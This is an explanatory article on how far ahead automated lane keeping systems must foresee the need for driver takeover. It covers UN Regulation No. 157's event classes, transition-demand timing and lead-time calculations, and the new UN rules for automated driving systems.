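# How far ahead automation must foresee its need for human help: planned, unplanned and imminent events

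## What it means for an automated system to ask for help in time

Many automated systems do most of a job themselves and leave the rest to a person. Such a system has to ask for help early enough for the person to give it, so it has to foresee that it will need help. How far ahead depends on how long the person takes to respond and on what the system can do alone if the person doesn't respond.

Engineers and regulators have worked on this problem in detail for cars. A central text is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. These systems keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long stretches without driver input. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. It covers only roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate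 the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways. The speed cap was 60 km/h in the first version and is now 130 km/h.

### One trip on the motorway

An imaginary car with such a system is travelling at 110 km/h. The driver switched the system on after joining the motorway and is now reading the news on the car's central screen.

The system may run only while certain conditions hold, such as the right kind of road, working sensors and weather that leaves the lane markings visible. Engineers call the whole set of conditions the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". The domain can be very narrow. Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that the German authorities approved at the end of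 2021, worked only in daylight and fine weather, in congested traffic on motorways covered by high-definition maps, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). The imaginary car has a wider domain, but the trip still reaches several of its limits.

In the first case, the route leaves this motorway for another at a junction 40 km ahead. The junction has been in the navigation system's route since the driver set the destination, and at 110 km/h that gives more than twenty minutes' notice. The car cannot take the junction by itself, so it must at some point issue a transition demand, which is an automated driving system's request for the driver to take back control. A light comes on, with a sound or a vibration, and the news the driver was reading disappears from the car's screen. A driver reading a paperback would not get that last cue. The driver looks up,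 takes the wheel and drives through the junction.

The hard part is choosing when to demand that the driver take over. A demand twenty minutes early makes the driver handle a stretch of road that the car can drive perfectly well, while one only five seconds early may not give a driver absorbed in an article enough time to take the wheel before the exit. If the driver doesn't respond at all, because of sleep or sudden illness, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop with the hazard lights on. The car stops on the hard shoulder if it can get there safely, and otherwise in its own lane. The demand has to come early enough to leave time for this stop as well.

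On the second motorway the driver switches the system on again, and after ten minutes there is fog. Fog isn't in the route plan, so unless a weather service or the road operator has reported it, the car can detect it only when it begins to obscure the sensors' view, perhaps a few seconds before the car enters it. The car slows down, keeps driving and immediately issues a transition demand. The driver now has seconds to respond, rather than the minutes available before the exit. The lane keeping rules give an unresponsive driver at least ten seconds before the automatic stop may begin, unless there is a severe failure, and the car must keep driving safely in thickening fog during that time.

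The fog clears, the driver goes back to the news, and a lorry ahead sheds part of its load. If a pallet lands 300 metres away, the case resembles the fog, and the car can ask for help. If it lands 60 metres away, the car will reach it in about two seconds, which is too soon for a person to look up from a screen, work out what is in the road and steer around it. The car has to brake or swerve by itself. Under the rules, a collision risk is imminent once braking more gently than 5 m/s² can no longer avoid the collision. At this speed, that threshold is a little over 90 metres from a stationary obstacle. An interview about the standard levels of driving automation in the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) makes the same point from the designer's side: turning control over to the person in a time-critical situation "doesn't make sense", so the vehicle has to manage the danger first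 and hand over afterwards.

The car brakes hard, avoids the pallet and drives on. Some kilometres later, one of its sensors fails without warning. The driver can still take over in good order, because the remaining sensors let the car hold its lane for a while after the transition demand. (After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the automatic stop may begin immediately.) The pallet gave two seconds of warning, which was too little for a human to take over. Who acts depends on the time between the moment the system recognises trouble and the moment it can no longer drive safely. After a failure, spare equipment provides that time, but for an exit or a fog bank the system has to foresee the event early enough.

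The foresight horizon is how long before an event a system can recognise that it is coming. The lead time, which driving studies call the time budget, is the time between a warning or request for help and the event. The lead time cannot be longer than the horizon, but it can be much shorter. For the exit, the horizon was over twenty minutes, and the designers could choose any lead time within it. For the fog, the horizon was so short that the lead time had to be as long as the horizon.

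### Supervising and looking away

How dangerous a late request is depends on what the driver was supposed to be doing before it came. SAE International, a standards organisation for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the relevant boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver. In a chart for the general public, SAE (2021) tells Level 2 drivers, "You must constantly supervise". At Level 3, drivers may look away until the system asks them to take over, and SAE's instruction is "When the feature requests, you must drive".

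The law draws the same boundary. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems and treats them as assistance that never replaces the driver, so responsibility never passes to the car. Its introduction acknowledges that such a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions at all, so the driver has to notice them.

Product names and the word "hands-free" blur this distinction. Ashby (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* that Mercedes-Benz is bringing a system to Germany at the end of 2026 that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Drivers must still be ready to take over at every moment, so they may not read the news.

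Suppose the driver had made the same trip in a Level 2 car. A driver who is watching the road sees the pallet fall and sees the fog bank coming, probably before the car's cameras register it. A warning would help, but the design does not rely on one. In a Level 3 car, the driver is looking at a screen, as the system permits, and learns of the fog only from the transition demand. If that demand comes late, nobody is watching for the hazards the car cannot handle, so lead time is a safety requirement at Level 3 but only a help at Level 2.

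SAE International's (2016) definition of Level 3 already included this requirement, stating that a system at this level can continue driving "for at least several seconds" after it has asked the person to intervene. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) also makes avoiding crashes part of the automated system's task from Level 3 upwards, so the system, rather than the driver, was responsible for avoiding the pallet at 60 metres.

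In the standard, the person in the seat is the "fallback-ready user". FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European vocabulary for automated mobility, gives the example of a car driving itself through a motorway jam. Emergency crews start sending all traffic off at an exit because of a serious crash, so the car issues a request and the user becomes the driver. Until then, the user may read but may not move to the back to sleep. Under the lane keeping rules, a driver who leaves the seat for more than a second, or unbuckles the belt, triggers a transition demand.

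The levels settle whose duty it is to notice the fog, but they are a weaker guide to who will notice it. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that a Level 2 driver also needs time to perceive a problem and react to it, and that people who supervise automation that works well soon trust it too much and respond more slowly. The introduction to Regulation No. 171 likewise warns that drivers supervise a system less closely the better it is. The monitoring the regulation requires can check a driver's hands and eyes but cannot directly detect whether the driver is thinking about the road. A Level 2 driver who stares ahead while thinking about something else could need a few seconds of lead time as much as the Level 3 driver with the news.

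### The central inequality

For any event that the system is meant to hand to a human, the foresight horizon must exceed the time the human needs plus the time the fallback needs. The fallback is what happens if the human does not respond. In the lane keeping car, it is the minimum risk manoeuvre.

The time allowed for the driver to respond and the time needed to stop must be added together because one follows the other. When the car issues the transition demand, it cannot determine whether the driver will respond, so it has to give a slow but willing driver enough time to take over before it begins to stop. If the horizon covers only the driver's time, a safe outcome depends on the driver responding. A horizon that covers only the stop lets the car stop safely without the driver, but it will also stop when the driver was about to take over, and a car standing on a motorway is itself a hazard.

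The exit satisfies the inequality with twenty minutes to spare. Whether the fog does depends on how early the car learns of it and how long it can keep driving once inside. The pallet at 60 metres fails it by a wide margin, so the car has to act alone. The car did not foresee the sensor failure, so the time it could keep driving with its remaining sensors replaces the horizon in the calculation.

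The same inequality applies to an aircraft that warns its pilots of converging traffic, a hospital score that alerts a doctor to a deteriorating patient, and a software agent that needs its user's consent for the next step.

A designer whose system fails the condition can make it detect events further ahead. Better sensors help, as do maps, weather reports and road-works data, which cover the road beyond any sensor's range, although events recognised earlier are usually less certain. Driving more slowly also lengthens the horizon, because the car takes longer to cover the distance its sensors can detect. A car that can detect an obstacle 200 metres away has about 6.5 seconds at 110 km/h and 24 seconds at 30 km/h. The lane keeping rules apply this relationship by requiring manufacturers to base the top speed they declare on the sensors' forward range. Lower speeds also make it easier to let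 a driver look away in a traffic jam than on the open motorway.

Another way to ask in time is to reduce the time needed after the request. The blank screen and the vibration are meant to draw the driver's attention back quickly, and a camera that checks whether the driver is awake prevents some of the slowest responses. Braking harder shortens the automatic stop, but it also gives the traffic behind less time to react. Both savings are limited. A driver who has been reading still has to look at the road and understand it before driving, even after a warning sound gets their attention.

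The last way is a fallback that needs no human. If the car can always bring itself to a safe stop, safety no longer depends on how quickly the human takes over, and the horizon has to cover only the fallback. This is the step from Level 3 to Level 4, at which the system must perform the fallback automatically. A Level 4 car may still ask its driver to take over, but a driver who sleeps through the request comes to no harm. The minimum risk manoeuvre only partly achieves this, because it may stop the car in a live lane in fog. That is better than driving on blind but much worse than a human steering to the next exit. Regulators partly addressed this problem when they raised the speed limit. Above 60 km/h, they approve only systems that can change lanes during the stop, for instance to reach a hard shoulder.

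UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. The draft regulation is not yet in force. According to a notice the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

Carmakers disagree about whether Level 3, the stage in between, is worth building. Mercedes and BMW are leaving it for the time being, according to *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* in the German trade magazine Autohaus. BMW cites weak demand for not offering the feature on the revised 7 Series, though it continues development (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). That reason is commercial but has something to do with the inequality, since a system confined to traffic jams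 on clear days meets the condition more easily but gives buyers little to pay for. Volkswagen, by contrast, has begun Level 3 tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to equip the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ with a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, and then to extend it to its petrol-powered SUVs and pickups (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

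## How the lane keeping rules sort events by the notice they give

Regulation No. 157 places the exit, the fog, the pallet at 60 metres and the failed sensor in four different classes, each with its own rule for when the car must ask for help. The definitions and the duties are in separate chapters, so a designer has to assemble the sorting procedure from both.

The most urgent class comes first. If a collision risk is already imminent by the 5 m/s² test, the car must act alone. If there is still room to brake but part of the car has stopped working, the event is a failure. Otherwise the event arises from the road ahead, and its class depends on whether the situation was known in advance.

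| Class | Example | When the transition demand must come | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned event | Motorway exit on the route | Early enough for the automatic stop to end before the event | Keeps driving |
| Unplanned event | Road works, bad weather | Upon detection | Keeps driving, more slowly if necessary |
| Failure | Loss of a sensor | Immediately upon detection | Keeps driving, but may begin to stop at once if the failure is severe |
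| Imminent collision risk | Pallet 60 metres ahead at 110 km/h | No demand required | Brakes or swerves, then carries on |

### Planned and unplanned events

For a planned event, paragraph 5.4.2.1 of the United Nations text requires the demand to come early enough for the minimum risk manoeuvre to bring the car to a standstill before the event if the driver does not respond. In the motorway junction example, the deadline for the demand is the last point at which the car can still wait for the driver and then stop short of the junction. The twenty minutes of notice don't affect that deadline. The regulation sets out the full calculation in the central inequality only for planned events.

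The rule sets the latest moment for the transition demand, and no provision sets an earliest one. Very early demands are still impractical, because a demand must become more insistent within four seconds, with a signal the driver can feel, and must stay that way until the driver takes over or the automatic stop begins. A car that issued its demand twenty minutes before the junction would keep buzzing until the driver took over. A manufacturer that wants to mention the junction early needs a gentler notice that does not count as a transition demand.

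An unplanned event is unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening". The regulation's examples are road works, bad weather, approaching emergency or police vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. Engineers can anticipate such events, but the system has no advance notice of when or where they will happen, so paragraph 5.4.2.2 requires it to issue a demand when it detects one. The manufacturer must also declare the types of situation in which the car will issue a demand and include them in the documents it submits for approval.

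A demand cannot lapse by itself and the system can't withdraw it, so a mistaken one disrupts the drive needlessly. If the fog turns out to be a thin patch that clears after three seconds, either the driver takes over on a clear road or the car eventually stops on one.

### Failures and imminent collisions

The regulation treats failures, such as the broken sensor, separately from unplanned events. Failures have their own definitions, their own timing rule in paragraph 5.4.2.3 and their own entry among the transition demand causes that the car's data recorder must log. The definition of an unplanned event would not fit them, because it covers things that are very likely to happen, and severe failures of the lane keeping system have, by definition, a very low probability.

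The timing rule is nearly the same for failures, since the system must issue a demand as soon as it detects one that affects its ability to meet the requirements. But the ten-second wait that the driver gets in fog does not apply if the failure is severe. Even then, the system must aim to make a safe handover possible.

Losing one sensor is normally an ordinary failure, and it becomes severe only if something else also affects safe operation. Losing an electronic control unit is severe. The regulation has a further category for severe failures of the vehicle, such as a loss of power, failed brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, which would also hamper a driver who took over. Manufacturers must declare which severe failures will make the car begin to stop immediately.

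When a collision is imminent, the system performs an emergency manoeuvre without handing control to the driver. It brakes, at full power if necessary, or steers around the obstacle. The system must give the driver a visual signal, but the rules don't require a sound. If the driver tries to switch the system off during the manoeuvre, it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. Afterwards the system continues to operate, and the driver can return to what they were doing. If the car hits something and traffic law requires a response, the system issues a transition demand.

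The 5 m/s² threshold is based on braking and doesn't account for how fast people respond. At 110 km/h, a car reaches it about three seconds from a stationary obstacle. A pallet five seconds away is therefore an unplanned event, and the car issues a demand, but a driver absorbed in an article can't be relied on to deal with the pallet in that time. For this reason, the regulation requires the car to be able to stop by itself before a blockage in its lane, from any speed up to its operational maximum. If the driver responds late, the car will already be braking or stopped, and the driver can then work out how to get past the pallet.

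### The clock after a transition demand

A transition demand may start with only a light and a sound. Within four seconds the system must escalate it and, unless the car is standing still, add a signal that the driver can feel. The car may slow down during the demand, but it generally may not stop unless the situation requires it, for instance because the lane is blocked. The ten-second wait before the minimum risk manoeuvre runs from the start of the demand.

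During the manoeuvre, the car is meant to slow at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over while it is slowing. Once it has stopped, the driver must restart the engine before using the system again.

Under these rules, the warning must become more insistent within four seconds, and the automatic stop may not begin for at least ten. Some papers misread the four seconds as the minimum transition time, and a designer who used that figure would give the driver six seconds too few. Neither figure is a minimum for the handover itself, because a driver who is already looking up may take the wheel after one second.

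The system switches off if the driver steers, or if the driver brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel. If the driver only takes hold of the wheel, the system switches off only if the driver is also attentive, which it checks from signs such as whether the driver is looking at the road ahead or the mirrors.

The regulation also sets time limits for checking that the driver is available, and here it does provide for a warning before the transition demand. The system looks for signs of availability, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. Unless at least two such signs have confirmed in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the system must give a distinctive warning. If the driver still doesn't react, it must issue a transition demand within 15 seconds.

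### No fixed horizon for unplanned events

The weakness of the rule for unplanned events is that it ties the demand to detection without specifying how early the system must detect an event. If two cars approach the same road works at the same speed, one may recognise the cones at 400 metres and the other at 150. Both satisfy paragraph 5.4.2.2 if they issue a demand upon detection, although the first driver gets more than twice as much notice. A manufacturer that pays for better sensors therefore takes on a duty to issue the demand earlier.

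Paragraph 5.4.2.2 applies alongside a requirement that every transition demand leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition to manual driving. A car that detects road works too late to leave that time breaches the requirement, however promptly it then issues the demand. In principle this closes the gap, and it gives the approval authority a reason to refuse a system that detects events too late. But the requirement gives no number, so much depends on what the manufacturer can persuade the authority to accept as sufficient.

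The regulation also requires "anticipatory behaviour", but only towards other road users, such as pedestrians and vehicles cutting in, and largely to avoid abrupt changes of speed. A stronger rule says the system must aim not to swerve into the next lane to escape a hazard that was already within its sensors' range before the collision became imminent. This encourages designers to make the system brake earlier. Neither provision covers fog or missing lane markings.

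The best part of the reply is that the United Nations text ties a system's top speed to how far ahead it can detect road users. The system must detect them at least 46 metres ahead if its top speed is 60 km/h, 110 metres ahead at 110 km/h and 150 metres ahead at 130 km/h. When rain or fog shortens this range, the system must have a way to compensate, such as driving more slowly. These distances assume braking at 5 m/s², so they ensure that the car can stop. They give the driver little time to take over, though, since a car at 110 km/h covers 110 metres in under four seconds.

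If the system detects an event only at the last moment, it must keep driving for the rest of the ten seconds after the event has begun. Say a system issues its demand when visibility falls to 200 metres. Ten seconds later visibility may be down to 100 metres, and the car must still be driving safely. Its designer therefore has to set the limit that triggers the demand well inside the conditions the system can handle. The regulation doesn't prescribe the size of this margin, but the system needs some margin to meet its duty to keep operating. The criticism is therefore right about the driver's notice, but a system that detects events late has to drive more slowly or cope for longer with the conditions that led to its demand.

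### Borderline cases

A planned event is one "known in advance", but the definition doesn't specify who must know. Suppose a road operator has published the location of some road works and the current map shows them, but the car still has last month's copy. If the system's own knowledge counts, the works are an unplanned event, and the demand may wait until the cameras detect the cones. If it is enough that the manufacturer could have known, they are a planned event, and the car should have been able to stop before reaching them.

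The first reading is more natural, because a car can't time a demand using information it doesn't have, and road works are the regulation's first example of an unplanned event. Awkwardly, this reading makes the duty less strict when the car's map is out of date. The timing rules don't correct for that, but the general duty to leave sufficient time still applies.

Now suppose the update arrives during the trip, when the works are 12 km away. It still makes sense to treat the works as planned, since the regulation gives the time of activation only as an example of when a planned event may be known. If the works stayed in the unplanned class and the update counted as detection, the car would have to issue its demand at once. Better information would then make the system worse to use, because the driver would have to take over for 12 km of clear motorway.

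A weather report of fog 5 km ahead is harder to classify, because it is less certain than a notice of road works. The regulation defines the sensors' detection range but not what counts as detecting an event, so a manufacturer could argue that the car has not detected the fog until its own sensors register it.

How some situations are classed depends on the car. Both definitions cover only situations that require a transition demand, and whether a situation requires one depends on what the system can do. The regulation lists an approaching ambulance as an unplanned event, but it also allows a car with suitable sensors to move aside, let the ambulance through and return to its lane, all without a transition demand. For a system that works only in daylight, as Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot did, sunset is a planned event because its time is known in advance, while darkness under a thundercloud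 is unplanned.

An event that is neither known in advance nor very likely, such as a light aircraft landing on the motorway, falls outside the definitions of planned and unplanned events. The general duties have to cover it. The system must manage all situations, recognise every situation in which it has to return control, and issue a demand when the road or the weather no longer allows it to operate.

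### French law and the new UN rules

The French highway code puts more weight on foresight. It requires an automated system to ask the driver to take over when it anticipates that it will leave its conditions of use, as well as when it has already left them. If a car received the report of fog but waited for its cameras to confirm it, the delay would be harder to defend under this wording than under "upon detection". The French rule still can't make a system anticipate what its sensors and data don't reveal, so it narrows the gap but doesn't set how far ahead a system must anticipate events either.

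The United Nations text that sets these classes and this timing took effect in January 2023. Proposals later that year did not change the timing. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists one on how the car records an aborted lane change and another on transitional provisions. The Council of the EU included Regulation No. 157 in a long list of regulations that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations might amend in June 2026.

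At that session, the forum adopted its global rules for automated driving as two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which both apply to any system from Level 3 upwards. There are two because the forum works under two treaties, as the law firm Covington explains in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulations under the 1958 treaty bind the countries that apply them, which include the EU members and Japan. Under the 1998 treaty, whose parties include the United States and China, a global technical regulation is a template for national law. Covington's article also wrongly classes No. 157 as a rule for driver assistance, though its introduction presents that regulation as the first regulatory step for an automated driving system.

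The United Nations notice opened an objection period for No. 185 that runs until the end of January 2027. If No. 185 passes, it will take effect on the day it counts as adopted, except in countries that have objected or declared they will not apply it yet.

The other text has no such date. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, explains that each party to the 1998 treaty should begin a national process to adopt all or part of a global regulation, and must give the forum written reasons if it concludes that it can't. China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. From July 2027, new types of Level 3 car there must be able to change lanes while stopping automatically after the user fails to take over.

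The new texts rely much less on fixed numbers than No. 157 does. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) records Japan's representative telling the forum in March that the drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is free of unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of the global regulation, found no quantitative performance requirements in it. Without a requirement like the ten-second wait in No. 157, a manufacturer would have to argue that the time its own system allows is long enough.

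This suits a regulation that must cover many kinds of vehicle, but it means the difficulty with "sufficient time" applies to the whole system. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the global regulation but objected that its general standard, the performance of "a competent and careful human driver", has no objective measure. It asked for performance criteria tied to specific scenarios.

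The new rules for fallback distinguish between systems that need a user to take over and systems that don't, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a supplier of vehicle security software. A system that needs a user must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". SAE proposed clarifying in the accompanying guidance document that both kinds of system must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving their ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

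That guidance is still a draft. The forum's working party on automated vehicles sent it forward for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the European Commission proposed rewording a passage on how much testing of the fallback response is "sufficient". The proposed wording asks manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios, and removes references to the number of test users and to statistical methods for setting that number.

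In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, proposed changes to both texts, including firmer rules on timing (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The sponsors say the current wording does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover starts. They want to allow an advance notice that tells the user, such as a driver twenty minutes from a junction, to prepare without starting the handover. Other changes would add features already in No. 157, such as escalating warnings and screens that go blank when the handover begins.

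The same proposals would require the car to go to its fallback if the user is not properly engaged when the time for the transition runs out. If there is too little time for a transition, the car would have to go straight to the fallback.

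## Working out how much notice is needed

The car must be able to stop before a planned event even if the driver never responds, so a designer can work backwards from the event to find the deadline for the transition demand. The automatic stop has to begin one braking distance before the event, and the demand has to begin one response window before the automatic stop begins.

Let v be the speed in metres per second, T the response window in seconds and a the deceleration during the stop in m/s². The stop takes v/a seconds and covers v²/(2a) metres, so

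lead time = T + v/a

distance = vT + v²/(2a)

The rules suggest 10 seconds for T, the shortest wait they normally allow before the automatic stop, and 4 m/s² for a, the hardest braking normally intended for that stop. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds and then needs nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. The demand must therefore come about 19 seconds and 524 metres before the event. At 60 km/h, it must come about 14 seconds and 201 metres before. Braking more gently from 130 km/h, at 2 m/s², raises the notice needed to about 28 seconds and 687 metres.

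These lead times include the final seconds of the stop, when the car is moving slowly. At a constant 130 km/h, the car would cover the 524 metres in 14.5 seconds. A system that calculates the time to the event from the car's current speed therefore has to issue the demand when that time reaches 14.5 seconds, rather than 19.

For the imaginary car doing 110 km/h towards its junction, the deadline falls about 420 metres before the junction. That is enough for the stop but leaves little time for a slow driver. Someone who takes the wheel at the end of the ten seconds has 117 metres, or under four seconds at that speed, to check the mirrors, signal and turn off. Researchers call the time left after the driver takes control the "takeover buffer". A designer who wants a larger buffer can place "the event" where the driver must start moving over, rather than at the junction.

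### Obstacles that appear too close for a ten-second wait

The threshold for an imminent collision risk uses the same braking term, with a deceleration of 5 m/s² and no response window. For a stationary obstacle at 130 km/h, the threshold is about 130 metres, or 3.6 seconds. At 60 km/h, it is 28 metres, or 1.7 seconds.

At 130 km/h, anything that first comes into view between 130 and 524 metres away is too far off to count as imminent but too close for the car to hold its speed for ten seconds and then stop gently. A car whose system first detects a blocked lane at 250 metres, for example, would reach it in 6.9 seconds. If the car held its speed while waiting for the driver, the collision would become imminent after 3.3 seconds, and the car would hit the obstacle three seconds before the driver's ten seconds ran out.

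So the car has to slow down while it requests a takeover, as the rules allow. If it brakes steadily at 2.7 m/s² from the moment it detects the obstacle, it stops after 13 seconds, about eight metres short. After ten seconds it is doing 33 km/h, 24 metres from the obstacle, so the driver gets the full ten seconds and takes over a slow car. If the car waited two seconds before braking, it would have to brake at almost 4 m/s² to stop in the same place.

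### What the required sensor range covers

Paragraph 7.1 of the United Nations text sets a minimum forward detection range for each top speed. The table compares some of these ranges with the distances from the two calculations.

| Top speed | Required detection range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Ten seconds, then a stop at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 201 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 284 m |
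| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 524 m |

Above 60 km/h, the required range exceeds the braking distance by roughly half a second of travel. That is all the time available between an obstacle coming within range and the brakes taking effect. The range is always less than a third of the distance in the last column, so a car with the minimum range can hold its speed for the full ten seconds before an event only if it knows about the event from another source, as it does with the junction on its route.

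The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, after allowing for wear over the vehicle's life. Testers check the declared distance on a track. The car must also keep checking itself, for instance by confirming after each start that it has detected at least one object at that distance or beyond.

A slippery road reduces the available braking and fog reduces the sensors' range, so the system must lower its maximum speed to allow for both. Suppose snow limits braking to 2 m/s² and the sensors still reach 150 metres. Even if it braked without delay, the car could stop within that distance only from 88 km/h or less. If the snowfall also halved the range, the limit would be 62 km/h. The working group that prepared the higher speed limit dealt with sensor range and reduced braking together, according to a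 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs.

### What lower speed, longer range and a better fallback buy

Of the three, speed has the largest effect, because reducing it shortens both terms of the distance. Dropping from 130 to 110 km/h shortens the distance by about 100 metres. Solving the formula for speed gives the highest speed at which a system can offer the full ten seconds without slowing down first. This is 72 km/h with 250 metres of range and about 46 km/h with 150 metres.

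At 130 km/h, each extra second of notice requires another 36 metres of detection range. A system that detects obstacles at 250 metres would have to more than double its range to hold its speed through the ten-second window. If it brakes early instead, it can give the driver the same ten seconds with its existing sensors.

Other traffic can also block a sensor's view, and even a range of 300 metres would then be no help. At 60 km/h the rules let the car follow another at 27 metres. If the car in front swerves at the last moment around a stopped vehicle, that vehicle may come into view little more than 30 metres ahead, just outside the distance at which a collision is imminent.

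A fallback that can change lanes usually needs more notice. The system should normally wait three seconds after the automatic stop begins before it starts to change lanes, and it should aim to keep the extra sideways acceleration within 1 m/s². At that limit, moving over by a lane width of 3.5 metres takes at least 3.7 seconds. A car that held 130 km/h during the wait and the lane change would need about 240 metres more than one that braked in its lane, or about 770 metres in all. Slowing down first reduces this distance, but if a designer uses the 524 metres for an in-lane stop in a system that heads for the hard shoulder, the system will issue the demand too late for the car to get there.

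The extra notice allows the car to stop somewhere safer. That is probably why the rules require this ability of any system with a declared top speed above 60 km/h, although they don't give a reason. RDW's *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority, describes the original version, which kept to a single lane, as primarily a traffic jam assistant. In a jam, the cars behind are also slow, and their drivers expect the car in front to stop. On an open motorway, a driver coming up behind at 130 km/h faces the same 130-metre threshold as the automated car did, and one who brakes too late hits with 4.7 times the energy of a car at 60 km/h.

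Even a system that can change lanes may not reach the hard shoulder. It may change lanes during the stop only if doing so reduces the risk, and it should aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s². If its rear sensors detect no vehicle, it must still assume that one is approaching from just beyond their range, in an ordinary lane at up to 30 km/h over the speed limit. A car with short-range rear sensors may therefore have to stay in the middle lane even when the shoulder is empty.

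Drivers may not let the manoeuvre finish either. In *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, Karakaya (2024) found in four studies that the manoeuvres drivers prefer differ from those the cars perform. This mismatch was the main reason drivers stepped in and resolved the situation themselves. The automation therefore may not have sole control in the seconds after T, as a driver may well take the wheel halfway through a lane change.

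### The competent driver as a benchmark

The ten-second window is for a driver who has been looking at something else. The regulation also uses a driver who is attentive throughout to decide which collisions the system itself must avoid. An active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex offers two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver as guidance on what is preventable in three kinds of traffic conflict: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. An assessor simulates the conflict with the model driver, and if that driver avoids the crash, the collision counts as preventable.

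| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the reaction to a cut-in | The other vehicle is over 0.375 m off the centre of its lane; braking also requires a collision less than 2 s away | The two vehicles' positions and speeds indicate a risk |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | Full, about 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 s | In proportion to the risk: up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² when the risk is critical |
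| Road surface | Friction of 1.0 (dry, with excellent grip) | Friction of 1.0 |

The second model contains a scaled-down version of the lead distance formula. For a stationary obstacle at 130 km/h, it registers a risk at about 190 metres, which covers 0.75 seconds of travel, a stop at 4 m/s² and a couple of metres to spare. The default driver in the traffic simulator SUMO keeps its distance by a rule of the same form, described by Alms and colleagues in a conference paper. A transition demand needs 524 metres, and almost all of the extra 330 metres or so is needed because the driver is allowed to look away.

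The regulation also has a binding rule for cut-ins, which allows less time than either model. The system must avoid the collision if the time left before impact exceeds 0.35 seconds plus the difference in speed divided by twice the braking rate of 6 m/s². If a car doing 90 km/h moves in front of one doing 130, the limit is about 1.3 seconds, or a gap of 14 metres. The rule applies if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

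How well the two models represent real drivers is in dispute. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, reconstructed 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, another vehicle cut in and an undistracted driver braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the data and let each model respond instead. If the driver had not reacted, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. Model 1 braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it reacted, typically by half a second, and crashed in three. Model 2 never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 events, five times by more than two seconds and once for a vehicle two lanes away.

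The three crashes happened when the other vehicle moved sideways quickly. Model 1 takes 1.15 seconds however abrupt the cut-in is, while people seem to respond faster when it is abrupt. The sample favours the humans somewhat, since a near-crash is by definition one the driver kept from becoming a crash. But a benchmark that crashes where ordinary attentive drivers didn't is still too lenient, because a system could match it and be worse than those drivers.

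Model 2 errs on the strict side, which is safer, but Olleja and colleagues object that it could class a collision as preventable when no human could have prevented it. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), the model's developers defend its early braking, arguing that good drivers slow down gently in anticipation. They found that this greatly reduces the number of unpreventable situations. Their model also matched real traffic data best of the four they compared, but those data came from everyday driving, which rarely shows how late a driver can brake and still avoid a collision.

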